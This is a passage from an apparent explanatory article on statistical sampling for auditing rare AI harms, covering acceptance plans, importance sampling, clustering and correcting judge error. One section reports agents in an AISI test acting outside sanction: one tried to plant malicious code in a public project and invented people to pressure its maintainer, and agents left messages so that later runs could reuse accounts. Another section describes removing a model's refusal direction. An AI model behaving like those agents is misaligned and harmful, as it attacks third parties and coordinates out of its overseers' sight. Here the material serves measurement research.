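| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.2% | 5% |

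A plan with c = 0, called a zero-acceptance plan, needs the smallest sample for a given consumer's risk. It is also easy to explain, since nobody has to defend taking no action after finding a harm. But if an auditor repeated the 60,000-conversation plan every week, even a service with one harmful conversation in a million would trigger it about three times a year. With a 5% error each way, a zero-acceptance plan can only distinguish rates that are at least 58 times apart. It makes sense when a single confirmed harm would justify the intervention, but here an auditor should expect to find one harm even when the service is working acceptably.

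Telling closer rates apart takes a larger sample. To separate the action threshold of 1 in 20,000 from the break-even rate of 1 in 10,000 at the same 5% error rates, the auditor would have to read about 314,000 conversations and act if 23 or more were harmful. Accepting more risk of error reduces the sample needed. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives 5% as the standard producer's risk and 10% as the standard consumer's risk. With those values, the auditor could separate 1 in 40,000 from 1 in 10,000 by reading about 80,000 conversations and acting if five or more were harmful.

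That convention protects the producer better than the consumer. An audit of harms should usually favor the consumer, because a missed alarm can do far more harm than a false one. If the auditor reads 92,000 conversations and still acts on finding five or more harmful ones, the chance of a missed alarm is 5% and the chance of a false alarm is 8%.

Reading 105,000 conversations at two minutes each would take one person 3,500 hours, or about 88 working weeks. A model judge makes samples of this size practical. Dobi and colleagues list typical budgets of 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 labels a day for three of Pinterest's policy areas, although a post usually takes less reading than a conversation.

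### Which industrial tradition fits

Factories have two main families of ready-made sampling plans. The textbook chapter *Lot-by-Lot Acceptance Sampling for Attributes* lists two forms of one family, the Dodge-Romig plans. The first form fixes the consumer's risk, which is the chance of accepting a lot with a stated rate of defects. The second limits the average share of defective items that leave the factory after inspectors have checked every item in the rejected lots and replaced the defective ones.

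The other family follows an international standard, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026). Its plans start from an acceptance quality limit, the worst average quality that the buyer will tolerate from a producer over a long series of lots. Rejecting lots is meant to put economic and psychological pressure on producers. The standard also caps the risk of accepting an occasional poor lot. The new edition, which ISO describes as the first replacement since 1999, adds procedures for skipping the inspection of some lots.

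A Dodge-Romig plan that fixes the consumer's risk suits an audit best, because one bad week can do serious damage even if the yearly average is fine. The pressure in the ISO system works only if an alarm has bad consequences for the AI company, such as an order from a regulator to use stricter filters. Defective chatbot answers can't be replaced as defective pieces can, because users have already read them by the time the auditor samples them. Replacement could work for outputs that the company holds before delivery, such as a batch of generated letters.

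### Reading more where harm is likely

Most of the 105,000 conversations in the plan above would be recipe requests, homework and code. An auditor can make better use of the same effort by scoring every conversation for risk with a classifier that needs little compute, then reading more of the high-scoring ones. The sample then no longer resembles the traffic, so the auditor has to correct for the uneven sampling.

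To correct for this, the auditor weights each sampled conversation by 1/π, where π is its probability of being sampled. A conversation with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being sampled therefore counts as a thousand conversations. Leipus (2026), in *Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms*, stresses that this works only if the auditor knows every π. A team that reviews only the highest-scoring cases has no such probabilities for the rest, and the share of harmful cases among those it read will overstate the true rate, sometimes by orders of magnitude.

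Suppose the invented service is at its action threshold, with 500 harmful conversations a week. The classifier puts 100,000 of the 10 million conversations in a high-risk group that contains 400 of the harmful ones. The other 100 are scattered among the remaining 9.9 million. The auditor reads 10,000 conversations from each group.

The high-risk sample should contain about 40 harmful conversations, each representing ten. The low-risk sample should contain 0.1 on average, and any found there represents 990. The weighted total is about 400 + 100 = 500, which matches the true number. Without the weights, the auditor would find 40 harms in 20,000 conversations and report a rate of 1 in 500, forty times too high.

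This design increases the number of harms found more than it increases precision. A simple random sample of 20,000 would contain one harmful conversation on average. This design finds forty times as many, but its estimate is only as precise as one from a simple random sample of about 48,500. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the low-risk group, where the auditor usually finds no harmful conversations but occasionally finds one, which adds 990 to the estimate.

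If the auditor can read 20,000 conversations, the estimate is most precise when about 3,300 come from the high-risk group and 16,700 from the low-risk group. This is as precise as a random sample of 70,000. The high-risk group's share of the reading is about 17 times its share of all conversations, but most of the reading is still in the low-risk group because that group is so large.

Now suppose the auditor reads 19,900 high-risk conversations and only 100 low-risk ones. In 999 audits out of 1,000, the low-risk sample contains no harm and the estimate is about 400. In the remaining audit, the sample contains one harmful conversation that stands for 99,000, and the estimate jumps to more than 99,000. The estimates still average 500 over many audits, but any single estimate is unlikely to be close to that.

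Dropping the low-risk group altogether is worse, because the estimate would stay at 400 whatever happened outside the high-risk group. If users discovered a phrasing that the classifier doesn't recognise, and harm in the low-risk group rose from 100 to 2,000 conversations a week, the auditor would have no chance of noticing. Reading 10,000 low-risk conversations would give an 87% chance of finding at least one harmful one. Every conversation therefore needs some chance of selection, including those with the lowest scores or no score at all because the classifier failed.

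### How Pinterest chooses its sample

Pinterest uses this method every day to estimate the share of views that go to posts breaking its rules. Dobi and colleagues give post j the weight

wⱼ = Cⱼ^ν × (sⱼ^γ + ε)

where Cⱼ is the number of views and sⱼ the risk score. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and score affect selection. The small constant ε keeps the weight above zero, and posts without a score get a stand-in value such as the day's median. The chance of drawing post j on any one draw is pⱼ = wⱼ / Σw, with the sum running over all posts viewed that day. In production, Pinterest sets both exponents to 1, so the weight is essentially views multiplied by risk score.

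To draw the sample, a program goes through the log once. For each post, it picks a random number U between 0 and 1 and calculates −ln(U)/wⱼ, where wⱼ is the post's weight. It keeps the posts with the smallest results, so posts with larger weights are more likely to be sampled. The program doesn't have to hold the whole log in memory, which matters with tens of millions of posts.

The estimate of the violating share is

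θ̂ = Σ (CᵢYᵢ / pᵢ) / Σ (Cᵢ / pᵢ)

where both sums run over the sampled posts and Yᵢ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. With Pinterest's settings, the views in Cᵢ / pᵢ cancel out, and each post counts in inverse proportion to its score. A violation with a score of 0.9 counts for a ninth as much as one with a score of 0.1. The score affects which posts the judge sees, but never serves as a label.

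Over a year of daily runs, sampling by views and risk score instead of views alone multiplied the share of violating posts in the sample by 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas, with the same label budget. Pinterest keeps the actual rates confidential, so outsiders can't check these gains or work out how much narrower the intervals became.

Dobi and colleagues measured interval widths in a simulation of 300,000 posts, 0.5% of them violating. A few posts drew a large share of the views, and the risk score was imperfect. For each setting, they drew 500 samples of 10,000 posts. Raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and made the 95% interval about 46% narrower. Without the score, Pinterest would need roughly 3.4 times as many labels to get an equally narrow interval. Violations in the simulation were a hundred times as common as harm at the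 invented service's threshold, so the gain for that service could differ.

Setting γ to 2 narrowed the interval by about another 15%, but setting it to 4 made the interval 2.9 times as wide as at 1, which is worse than ignoring the score. With γ at 4, about 20% of the sampled posts were violations, but the weights were so uneven that a post with a score of 0.1 counted 6,561 times as much as one with a score of 0.9. A handful of low-scoring posts therefore determined the result.

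Pinterest's warning sign for this is an effective sample size that depends only on the weights:

effective sample size = (Σaᵢ)² / Σaᵢ², with aᵢ = Cᵢ / pᵢ

If all the weights are equal, this equals the number of posts sampled. In the simulation, it fell to 43% of that number when γ was 1, 8% when γ was 2 and about 1% when γ was 4.

This formula, due to the statistician Leslie Kish, doesn't account for the precision gained by finding more harms. In the earlier example with 10,000 readings from each group, it gives an effective sample size of about 10,200, although the design is as precise as a random sample of 48,500. It can also miss a loss of precision. When Dobi and colleagues made the simulated risk score much less accurate, the interval grew 63% wider while Kish's figure stayed about the same. The estimates remained within 0.3% of the truth on average, because the weights correct for a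 poor score as well as a good one. Since the formula can miss these changes in precision, Pinterest tracks the number of violations found alongside the effective sample size, and advises teams to use the smallest γ that finds enough violations.

### Sampling a model's possible answers

A log contains one answer each time someone asks a question, but a language model picks its words partly at random and could have answered differently. If a question has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer and 1,000 people ask it in a week, the log will probably contain no harmful answer to it. If the question then spreads on social media and a million people ask it, about 100 of them will get a harmful answer.

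The harm rate in traffic combines two things:

θ = Σ f(c) × Q(c)

where f(c) is the share of traffic that consists of question c, and Q(c) is the probability that the model answers it harmfully. A sample of logs estimates the total. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate Q(c) for one question at a time, which an auditor can do before anyone has asked it. Their method doesn't reveal how often people ask.

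Testing a model only once on each request can be misleading. Researchers put 313 harmful requests, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details, to five small open models. When each model gave only its most predictable answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the models gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%. Even the most resistant model, Olmo-3-7B, rose from 0.3% to 18%.

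Generating 10,000 answers to every question is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They generate answers from an altered, less safe version of the model and correct for the alteration:

Q̂(c) = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ | c) / q(xᵢ | c)

Here k is the number of answers, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if the judge finds answer xᵢ harmful and 0 otherwise. The last two terms are the probabilities that the original model (p) and the unsafe version (q) give exactly that answer. If the unsafe version is 5,000 times as likely as the original model to give a harmful answer, that answer counts as 1/5,000 of a harm.

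To make the unsafe version, the researchers compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests. The difference gives them a direction associated with refusing, which they partly remove while the model writes. They can also blend the unsafe version's word probabilities with the original's, or have the unsafe version write the opening and the original finish the answer. Blending keeps the probability of any answer the original could give above zero, for the same reason that Pinterest adds ε to its weights.

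Removing too much of the refusal direction causes the same problem as setting γ too high. The altered model gives many harmful answers, but they are less like the original model's, and the estimate becomes erratic. The researchers therefore try a range of settings on a tenth of the questions and keep the one that best approximates the original model's harmful answers.

The method's estimates from 1,000 answers per question mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers. Across all their tests, Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and say that 500 answers are enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. If 1 in 10,000 answers is harmful, an auditor who draws 500 ordinary answers has a 95% chance of seeing no harm. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts in response to leading but harmless questions, and it reduced the number of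 samples needed most when those were rare.

The check is weak for much smaller probabilities. The comparison left out questions for which none of the 10,000 ordinary answers was harmful, and by the rule of three such a question could still have a harm rate of up to 3 in 10,000. Some published estimates are far lower, including one of 5 in a trillion, and the study does not confirm that they are accurate.

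Small changes in wording matter more than that uncertainty. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the models being tested. The model Phi-4's estimated chance of answering harmfully was about 1 in a million for a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 19% for the worst rewrite, which asked how xenophobic beliefs could be "most potently spread". An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how a model will respond to the same request in other words.

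The researchers suggest estimating Q for many questions and using the spread to predict the worst case among new ones. They fitted their prediction to 30% of the rewrites, and it closely matched the worst cases in the other 70%. This was a fairly easy test because they divided the rewrites at random, so most of the "new" questions closely resembled ones used for the fit. Real users will also ask about things that were not on the list.

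The method needs the model's weights, so an outside auditor who has only logs can't use it. Angell and colleagues tested it on single questions to models that don't reason before answering. They explain how it could extend to reasoning models and longer conversations, though for conversations the auditor would also have to simulate the user's replies.

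## How clustering changes the sample

The sample sizes above assume that harmful conversations occur independently, but one persistent user or one badly built application can produce many. Suppose the invented service has 500,000 accounts with 20 conversations each per week, and two auditors each take 3,000 random accounts and read all 60,000 of their conversations from one week. Both find ten harmful conversations and estimate a rate of 1 in 6,000, but the first auditor's ten come from ten accounts and the second's all come from one.

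If each auditor had drawn a harmless account in place of one affected account, the first auditor's count would have been nine and the second's zero. With ten independent finds, the 95% interval for the expected number is 4.8 to 18.4, so the first auditor knows the rate to within about a factor of two. With one find, the interval is 0.025 to 5.6. Even if the second auditor knew that every affected account produces exactly ten harms, the true rate could be as low as a fortieth of the estimate or more than five times the estimate.

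### The design effect

The design effect is the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of an estimate. To derive it, score each conversation 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not. With a harm rate of θ, each score has variance σ² = θ(1 − θ). Let ρ be the correlation between any two conversations from the same account, and m the number of conversations the auditor reads in each account. The variance of an account's total is the sum of m individual variances and m(m − 1) terms for the pairs:

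variance of the total = mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Independent conversations would give mσ². Different accounts are independent of each other, so the extra factor carries over unchanged to the estimate from the whole sample:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 conversations per account and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. The auditors' 60,000 conversations are then only as informative as 12,500 independent ones.

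For rare harms, ρ is almost exactly the chance that a second conversation from an account is harmful when the first one is. If ρ is 0.2, an auditor who finds one harm has about a one in five chance of finding another in the next conversation from that account. When clusters are large, a far weaker correlation can make a sample much less precise. If an auditor reads all 5,000 conversations from each sampled application and the correlation within applications is 0.01, the design effect is about 51.

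Accounts also differ in size, and heavy users raise the design effect. The formula still works if we replace m with Σmᵢ²/Σmᵢ, where mᵢ is the number of conversations from account i. If half the accounts have one conversation and half have 39, the average is still 20, but the design effect rises from 4.8 to 8.4.

A decision plan that ignores clustering can have much higher error rates than intended. Without clustering, reading 105,000 conversations and acting if at least six are harmful gives a 5% chance of a false alarm when the harm rate is 1 in 40,000, and a 5% chance of a missed alarm when it is 1 in 10,000. Suppose instead that all harm comes from a few bad accounts, each giving harmful answers in a fifth of its conversations, which makes the correlation within accounts about 0.2. If the auditor draws the same number of conversations by taking every conversation from 5,250 accounts, the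 chance of a false alarm rises to 19% and the chance of a missed alarm to 27%. To bring both back to about 5%, the auditor has to read 4.8 times as many conversations, or 504,000, and act if at least 27 are harmful.

Drawing conversations at random from the whole log avoids most of the loss of precision from clustering. In a random sample of 60,000 conversations out of 10 million, each one shares an account with only 0.11 other sampled conversations on average, so the design effect is about 1.02.

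Even with random draws, clustering makes the weekly total of harmful conversations itself vary more. If about 500 accounts a week each produce one harmful conversation, the weekly total has a standard deviation of about 22. If about 50 accounts produce ten each, the standard deviation is about 71. A rise from 500 to 600 would be strong evidence of a change in the first case but could easily be chance in the second.

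### More accounts or more conversations per account

An auditor may still want to read several conversations per account, because a reviewer who already knows the context can judge the next conversation faster. Entomologists who sample leaves on plant stems have the same choice. Binns and Nyrop give the variance for this two-stage sampling, in which the sampler first picks stems and then picks leaves on each. For c accounts with m conversations from each, it is

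V = s₁²/(cm) + s₂²/c

where s₁² is the variance between conversations within an account, and s₂² is the variance between accounts. Reading more conversations per account shrinks only the first term, while adding accounts shrinks both. The correlation ρ equals s₂²/(s₁² + s₂²), and substituting it into the formula gives the design effect again.

The table shows what 60,000 conversations are worth when the correlation is 0.2.

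| Accounts | Conversations from each | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 60,000 |
| 30,000 | 2 | 1.2 | 50,000 |
| 12,000 | 5 | 1.8 | 33,300 |
| 6,000 | 10 | 2.8 | 21,400 |
| 3,000 | 20 | 4.8 | 12,500 |

With only 3,000 accounts, the effective sample size can never exceed 3,000 / 0.2 = 15,000, however many conversations the auditor reads in each.

If opening an account costs nothing extra, reading one conversation per account is best. If it costs as much as reading r conversations, reading about √(r × (1 − ρ)/ρ) conversations per account gives the most precise estimate for a given budget, where ρ is the correlation between conversations in the same account. For example, if ρ is 0.2 and opening an account costs as much as reading five conversations, the best number to read per account is four or five.

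### The chance of missing every harm

The design effect is enough to calculate the variance of an estimate, but not the probability that a sample contains no harms. Suppose the harm rate is at the action threshold of 1 in 20,000 and the auditor reads all 20 conversations in each of 3,000 accounts. If harms are independent, the chance of finding none is 5%. If one account in 4,000 has a harm rate of 20% and the rest have a rate of zero, the chance is 48%. If harm rates follow a beta distribution across accounts, with the same average and the same correlation within accounts, it is 32%. To calculate this chance, the auditor therefore needs a model of how harms are distributed across accounts.

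The usual choice is the negative binomial distribution. Independent harms would give counts per account that follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. The negative binomial allows each account its own underlying rate, drawn from a gamma distribution, which is skewed so that most accounts can have very low rates and a few very high ones. With an average of μ harms per account,

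variance = μ + μ²/k

The dispersion parameter k sets the amount of clustering. A smaller k means that fewer accounts hold more of the harm, and as k grows, the distribution approaches the Poisson. The chance that an account has no harm at all is

P(0) = (1 + μ/k)^(−k)

For a probability β of finding no affected account, the auditor has to read

n = −ln(β) / (k × ln(1 + μ/k))

accounts. Take a fairly common harm, such as an insulting reply, that averages 0.05 per account per week. If harms were independent, 60 accounts would give a 95% chance of finding at least one affected account. With k = 0.01, it takes about 167.

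| k | Variance divided by mean | Accounts affected | Harms per affected account | Accounts for a 95% chance of one affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 4.9% | 1.0 | 60 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 4.8% | 1.05 | 61 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 4.0% | 1.3 | 74 |
| 0.01 | 6 | 1.8% | 2.8 | 167 |
| 0.001 | 51 | 0.4% | 13 | 760 |

The required sample size depends on how the clustering parameter k compares with the mean, so when harms are rare, only a very small k makes much difference. Entomologists would call a k of 1 strong clustering in a pest that averages five per leaf, but it hardly changes the sample size for rare harms.

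Reading every conversation from 167 accounts means reading about 3,340 conversations. An auditor who instead read one conversation from each of 1,200 accounts would have the same 95% chance of finding a harm, with about a third of the reading.

### Estimating k from a few harms

The simplest estimate of k comes from rearranging the formula for the variance. If the sampled accounts have a mean count of x̄ and a variance of s², then

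k = x̄² / (s² − x̄)

When the sample contains few harms, moving one of them to a different account can greatly change the estimate of k. Suppose an auditor reads 1,000 accounts and finds five harmful conversations. If they are in five different accounts, the variance is slightly below the mean and the formula gives a negative k, which the auditor would have to interpret as no clustering. If two of the five share an account, k is 0.013. If all five share one, k is 0.00125. Based on these estimates, the auditor would plan to read about 600, 710 or 1,490 accounts, respectively, in the next audit for a 95% chance of finding an affected one.

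Binns and Nyrop explain that when a plan's k is too low, the sampler checks more units than necessary and gets better precision than promised. When k is too high, the precision is worse than promised. An auditor who is unsure should therefore favour a low k.

They also describe a two-step procedure, which they say works quite well. The sampler estimates k from the first part of the sample and uses the estimate to plan the rest. Growers can do this because they usually find plenty of insects in the first part. An auditor of rare harms would probably have to combine many weeks of audits to estimate k, which assumes that k stayed the same throughout.

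A serious test of the distribution can take a lot of data. *Predicting the Distribution of Aflatoxin Test Results from Farmers' Stock Peanuts* describes a study of aflatoxin, a poison made by moulds, in which researchers took 900 kg of peanuts from each of 40 lots and divided each portion into 150 samples of three sizes, giving 6,000 samples in total. They chose lots already known to be contaminated so that there would be poison to measure.

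### How the variance grows with the mean

Ecologists often avoid fixing k by fitting a relation between the variance and the mean. The most popular is Taylor's power law:

variance = a × mean^b

Independent counts have a = 1 and b = 1. To fit the law, a researcher samples many fields, plots the logarithm of each field's variance against the logarithm of its mean, and draws a straight line through the points. The line's slope is b. The researcher can then predict the variance at a threshold density before a field reaches it, and use that variance to calculate k.

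Binns and Nyrop use 3.33 × mean^1.39 as the variance of mite counts in Quebec apple orchards. This gives a variance of 31 and a k of 0.95 at an average of five mites per sample unit, but a variance of 1.3 and a k of 0.32 at half a mite per unit. A grower who measured k in a heavily infested orchard and used it in a lightly infested one would therefore be using a value about three times too high.

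Taylor's law becomes unreliable for rare events. Below an average of about 0.046 mites per unit, the orchard formula gives a variance smaller than the mean, which implies that the mites are spread more evenly than they would be by chance and makes k negative. An auditor who fitted the law to common harms and extrapolated to rare ones could wrongly conclude that the rare harms are not clustered.

Clustering is also easy to miss in field data when densities are low. *Enumerative and Binomial Sequential Sampling Plans for the Multicolored Asian Lady Beetle* (Galvan, Burkness and Hutchison, 2007) reports 49 sets of counts from vineyards in Minnesota and Wisconsin. The beetles were clustered, but they looked closer to random where they were scarce. The lowest average was 0.004 beetles per bunch of grapes, and no set covered more than 340 bunches. A sample at that density would contain one or two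 beetles, too few to show clustering even if it exists.

The Japanese entomologist Iwao's alternative uses *mean crowding*, the average number of other individuals that share a unit with each individual. If ten harmful conversations are in one account, each has nine others for company and the mean crowding is 9. If they are in ten accounts, it is 0. In general,

mean crowding = mean + variance/mean − 1

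Iwao observed that mean crowding often rises with the mean along a straight line, A + B × mean. Rearranging gives

variance = (A + 1) × mean + (B − 1) × mean²

When A is 0, Iwao's relation gives the variance of a negative binomial with a constant k of 1/(B − 1). As harms become rarer, the variance divided by the mean approaches A + 1, whereas under Taylor's law it falls towards zero. That makes Iwao's relation safer to extend to rare harms, provided A isn't negative.

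Both relations usually describe existing counts well, according to Binns and Nyrop, but researchers dispute how well they predict new ones. Taylor's b can differ between sites across a continent and may depend on pesticide use. The negative binomial fits counts of European corn borers at some densities but not at others. A later section discusses whether k or b from one AI system can be used for another.

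### Fitting the model to agent runs

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which AI agents with live internet access tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer into approving it.

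The 19 actions fell in ten of the 122 runs. If they had been independent, they would have fallen in about 18 runs, and the chance of ten or fewer would have been less than one in ten million. Setting the share of unaffected runs, 112/122, equal to (1 + μ/k)^(−k), with μ = 19/122 = 0.156, gives a negative binomial k of about 0.08. With that k, an auditor would need 35 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one affected run, compared with about 20 if the actions were independent.

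This k is a rough figure. The variance-based formula would give values from 0.04 to 0.19, depending on how many actions each affected run contained.

Part of the clustering comes from combining models that behaved differently. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs, and the five other models took none in 44 runs. If Mythos 5's actions were independent, they would fall in about 14 runs instead of nine, and k for that model alone rises to about 0.24. The remaining clustering is hard to explain by luck, since independent actions would fall in nine or fewer runs about once in 3,000 tries.

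The pooled k of 0.08 therefore describes none of the seven models. An auditor who knows which model produced each output should sample each model separately and weight the results by each model's traffic, so that differences between models no longer add to the sampling error. The auditor should do the same for any other division known in advance, such as consumer and business accounts. The section on hotspots covers how to find clusters that are not known in advance.

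The runs weren't independent either, although the negative binomial assumes they are. One agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, offering to collaborate and explaining how to reuse its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. AISI says that most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained line of activity. Some runs also shared a faulty prompt that led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the rules. The ten affected runs are therefore weaker evidence than ten independent incidents would be. They also can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, because AISI deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

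### Recording only whether a unit is affected

A grower can record only whether each plant has any insects, instead of counting every insect. Entomologists call this binomial or presence-or-absence sampling. The grower then compares the share of plants with insects to a threshold that corresponds to the economic threshold.

Galvan and colleagues found that about 12% of grape bunches were infested when beetles averaged 0.2 per bunch. If the beetles had been distributed independently, they would have infested 18%. The researchers converted six thresholds, from 0.05 to 0.6 beetles per bunch, into shares of infested bunches from 3% to 31%. In simulations, a grower using plans based on these shares inspected 19 to 26 bunches on average and made the right decision 83% to 96% of the time. Plans that counted every beetle needed 180 bunches for ordinary pest management and 546 for research.

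That comparison exaggerates the benefit of not counting. The counting plans were for estimating the number of beetles to a set precision, while the presence-or-absence plans were only for deciding whether to spray, which is easier.

An auditor would save less reading than a grower does. The auditor can stop reading an account after finding one harmful conversation, but with a mean of 0.05 harms per account and k = 0.01, more than 98% of accounts contain no harms, and the auditor has to read those to the end. The more useful gain is that one account with hundreds of harms can't dominate the result.

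However, the share of affected accounts can be a poor guide to total harm, because converting one into the other requires the clustering parameter k. If 1.8% of accounts are affected, the average is 0.175 harms per account when k is 0.005, 0.05 when k is 0.01, and 0.029 when k is 0.02.

A tally threshold can reduce this problem. The sampler chooses a number T and records a unit as affected only if it contains more than T individuals. Plain presence-or-absence sampling has T = 0. Binns and Nyrop compare T = 0 with T = 7 for the Quebec mites, using plans designed to distinguish an average of 3.5 mites per unit from 7.5. The grower checks one unit at a time and stops when there is enough evidence to meet the plan's target error rate.

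| Tally threshold T | Target error rate | Average density with a 90% chance of no action | Average density with a 10% chance of no action | Most units needed on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2.2 | 9.3 | 20 |
| 0 | 1% | 2.5 | 8.5 | 122 |
| 7 | 20% | 2.8 | 8.7 | 8 |
| 7 | 1% | 4.3 | 6.2 | 80 |

A better plan has the two densities closer together. With T = 0, checking six times as many units barely narrows the gap between them. With T = 7, the stricter plan uses fewer units, and the gap is about a third as wide as at T = 0.

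More sampling doesn't help much when T is 0 because the main uncertainty is about k. Suppose the orchard averages five mites per unit. With k = 1, 83% of units have at least one mite, but with k = 0.5 only 70% do. A grower who saw 70% and assumed k = 1 would estimate 2.3 mites per unit and might not spray. With T = 7, being wrong about k hardly matters, because the share of units with more than seven mites is 23% if k = 1 and 22% if k = 0.5.

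The same method works for rare harms if they are strongly clustered. The next table compares two thresholds for recording an account, any harm (T = 0) and at least four harms (T = 3).

| Average harms per account | k | Accounts with any harm | Accounts with four or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.005 | 1.2% | 0.41% |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 1.8% | 0.42% |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 2.5% | 0.33% |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 2.4% | 0.83% |

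An auditor who records accounts with any harm can't tell a doubling of harm from a change in clustering, since both raise the share of such accounts from 1.8% to about 2.4%. If the auditor instead records only accounts with at least three harms (T = 3), the share doubles when harm doubles and changes much less when k changes. However, the auditor then needs to sample about 710 accounts instead of 167 for a 95% chance of finding one that qualifies. Using T = 3 also assumes that harms still follow the negative binomial distribution. If the clusters broke up and every affected account had just one harm, the auditor would find no qualifying accounts.

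### Poison in peanuts

Food inspectors face an extreme form of clustering when they test nuts for aflatoxin. A few heavily contaminated nuts can hold most of the poison in a large lot, so two samples from the same lot can give very different results.

Whitaker, Dickens and Chew, in *Development of Statistical Models to Simulate the Testing of Farmers Stock Peanuts*, modelled three ways of testing samples from the same kind of lot. They used the negative binomial for two chemical tests for aflatoxin, but the Poisson for the third method, in which an inspector counts the kernels with visible mould. One explanation is that mouldy kernels are scattered fairly independently through the lot, while the amount of aflatoxin in each varies enormously. Affected accounts might likewise turn up independently, so that an auditor could count them with the simple formulas, but the number of harmful conversations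 in each might vary too much for those formulas to work for conversations.

Inspectors also can't test a whole sample chemically, so they take a smaller portion of it, which adds more error. Whitaker, in *Sampling Granular Foodstuffs for Aflatoxin*, calculated operating characteristic curves for the American peanut programme of 1976 that include the errors from sampling, taking the smaller portion and chemical analysis. An auditor who samples accounts, then conversations within them, and then relies on a fallible judge has to combine three sources of error in the same way, and a more accurate judge doesn't reduce the error from sampling too few accounts.

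Some contaminants are not clustered. Whitaker, Slate and Giesbrecht (2008), in *Designing Sampling Plans to Detect Foreign Material*, took 88 samples of 9 kg from each of six commercial lots of shelled peanuts and recorded the share of foreign material in each sample. These shares varied about as much as the binomial distribution predicts for independent pieces. An inspector who assumed a design effect of 4.8 for those lots would have tested nearly five times as many peanuts as necessary.

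## Allowing for misjudged and hidden harms

The sample sizes so far assume that the judge never mislabels a conversation. Two numbers describe how a real judge goes wrong. Recall, r, is the share of harmful conversations that the judge flags. The false positive rate, f, is the share of harmless conversations that the judge flags by mistake. If a share θ of all conversations is harmful, the judge rightly flags r × θ of the total and wrongly flags f × (1 − θ), so

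measured rate = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

When harm is rare, f applies to almost the whole sample and r to almost none of it.

### Twenty false flags for every harm

Suppose the invented service is at its action threshold of 1 in 20,000, and the judge has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. Under the fixed-sample plan, the auditor checks 105,000 conversations and acts if at least six are harmful. That sample contains about five harmful conversations, most of which the judge catches, but the judge also flags about 105 harmless ones. An auditor who counted every flag as a harm would almost always act, even if the service had no harmful conversations.

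Even with a far better judge, one with perfect recall and a false-positive rate f of only 1 in 100,000, the plan's chance of a false alarm at a harm rate of 1 in 40,000 would rise from 5% to 17%.

A judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is much higher on test sets than on real traffic because test sets contain far more harm. Precision equals r × θ divided by the measured rate. For the judge with an f of 0.1%, it is about 4% on the service's traffic but 99.9% on a test set in which half the conversations are harmful. *Baszta* (2026), which presents a Polish safety classifier, cites precisions of 11.4%, 31.6% and 77.7% for three existing classifiers on real traffic, where a few percent of messages were harmful. A classifier that flags too readily can have low precision on such traffic and still score well on a test set like one of *Baszta*'s, which is 43.7% harmful.

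*SITO* (2026) tested a commercial text-safety service, and three categories had false positives. It calculated that if 1% of messages were harmful, only 18% to 36% of flags in those categories would be correct. The test deliberately used harmless messages that resembled harmful ones, so ordinary traffic would probably produce fewer false flags. But with the same error rates, if only 1 in 20,000 messages were harmful, about one flag in 360 would be correct in the best of those categories.

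### Correcting the measured rate

An auditor who knows r and f can solve the equation above for the true rate:

θ = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978 for disease screening. In the example, the measured rate is 0.1045%. Subtracting 0.1% and dividing by 0.899 gives 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000. If r equals f, the correction is impossible, because the judge flags harmful and harmless conversations equally often.

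Dobi and colleagues calculate how far the uncorrected rate is off, as a share of the true rate:

relative error = f/θ − (1 − r + f)

Missed harms can lower the measured rate by at most 100%, but false positives raise it by a proportion of about f/θ (the false positive rate divided by the true rate of harm), which grows without limit as harm becomes rarer. With an f of 0.1% and a recall of 90%, the measured rate is about 21 times the true rate when the true rate is 1 in 20,000. At the same f and recall, the two kinds of error cancel when the true rate is about 1%. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts to minimise false positives while limiting how much recall it gives up.

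Pinterest also treats a sudden rise in the measured rate as suspect. Staff run the judge again on the same posts and send policy experts the flagged posts that most influence the estimate. If the experts find that the judge caused the rise, staff measure r and f again and correct the estimates for the affected days.

Otherwise Pinterest usually reports the uncorrected rate. As a rule of thumb, it corrects the rate when f exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between the model's labels and human labels approaches the smallest change it wants to detect. At the invented service, f makes up 96% of the measured rate, so the rate needs correcting by this rule. At the action threshold, the service could skip the correction only if the judge's false positive rate were below about 1 in 200,000.

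### When the correction is useless

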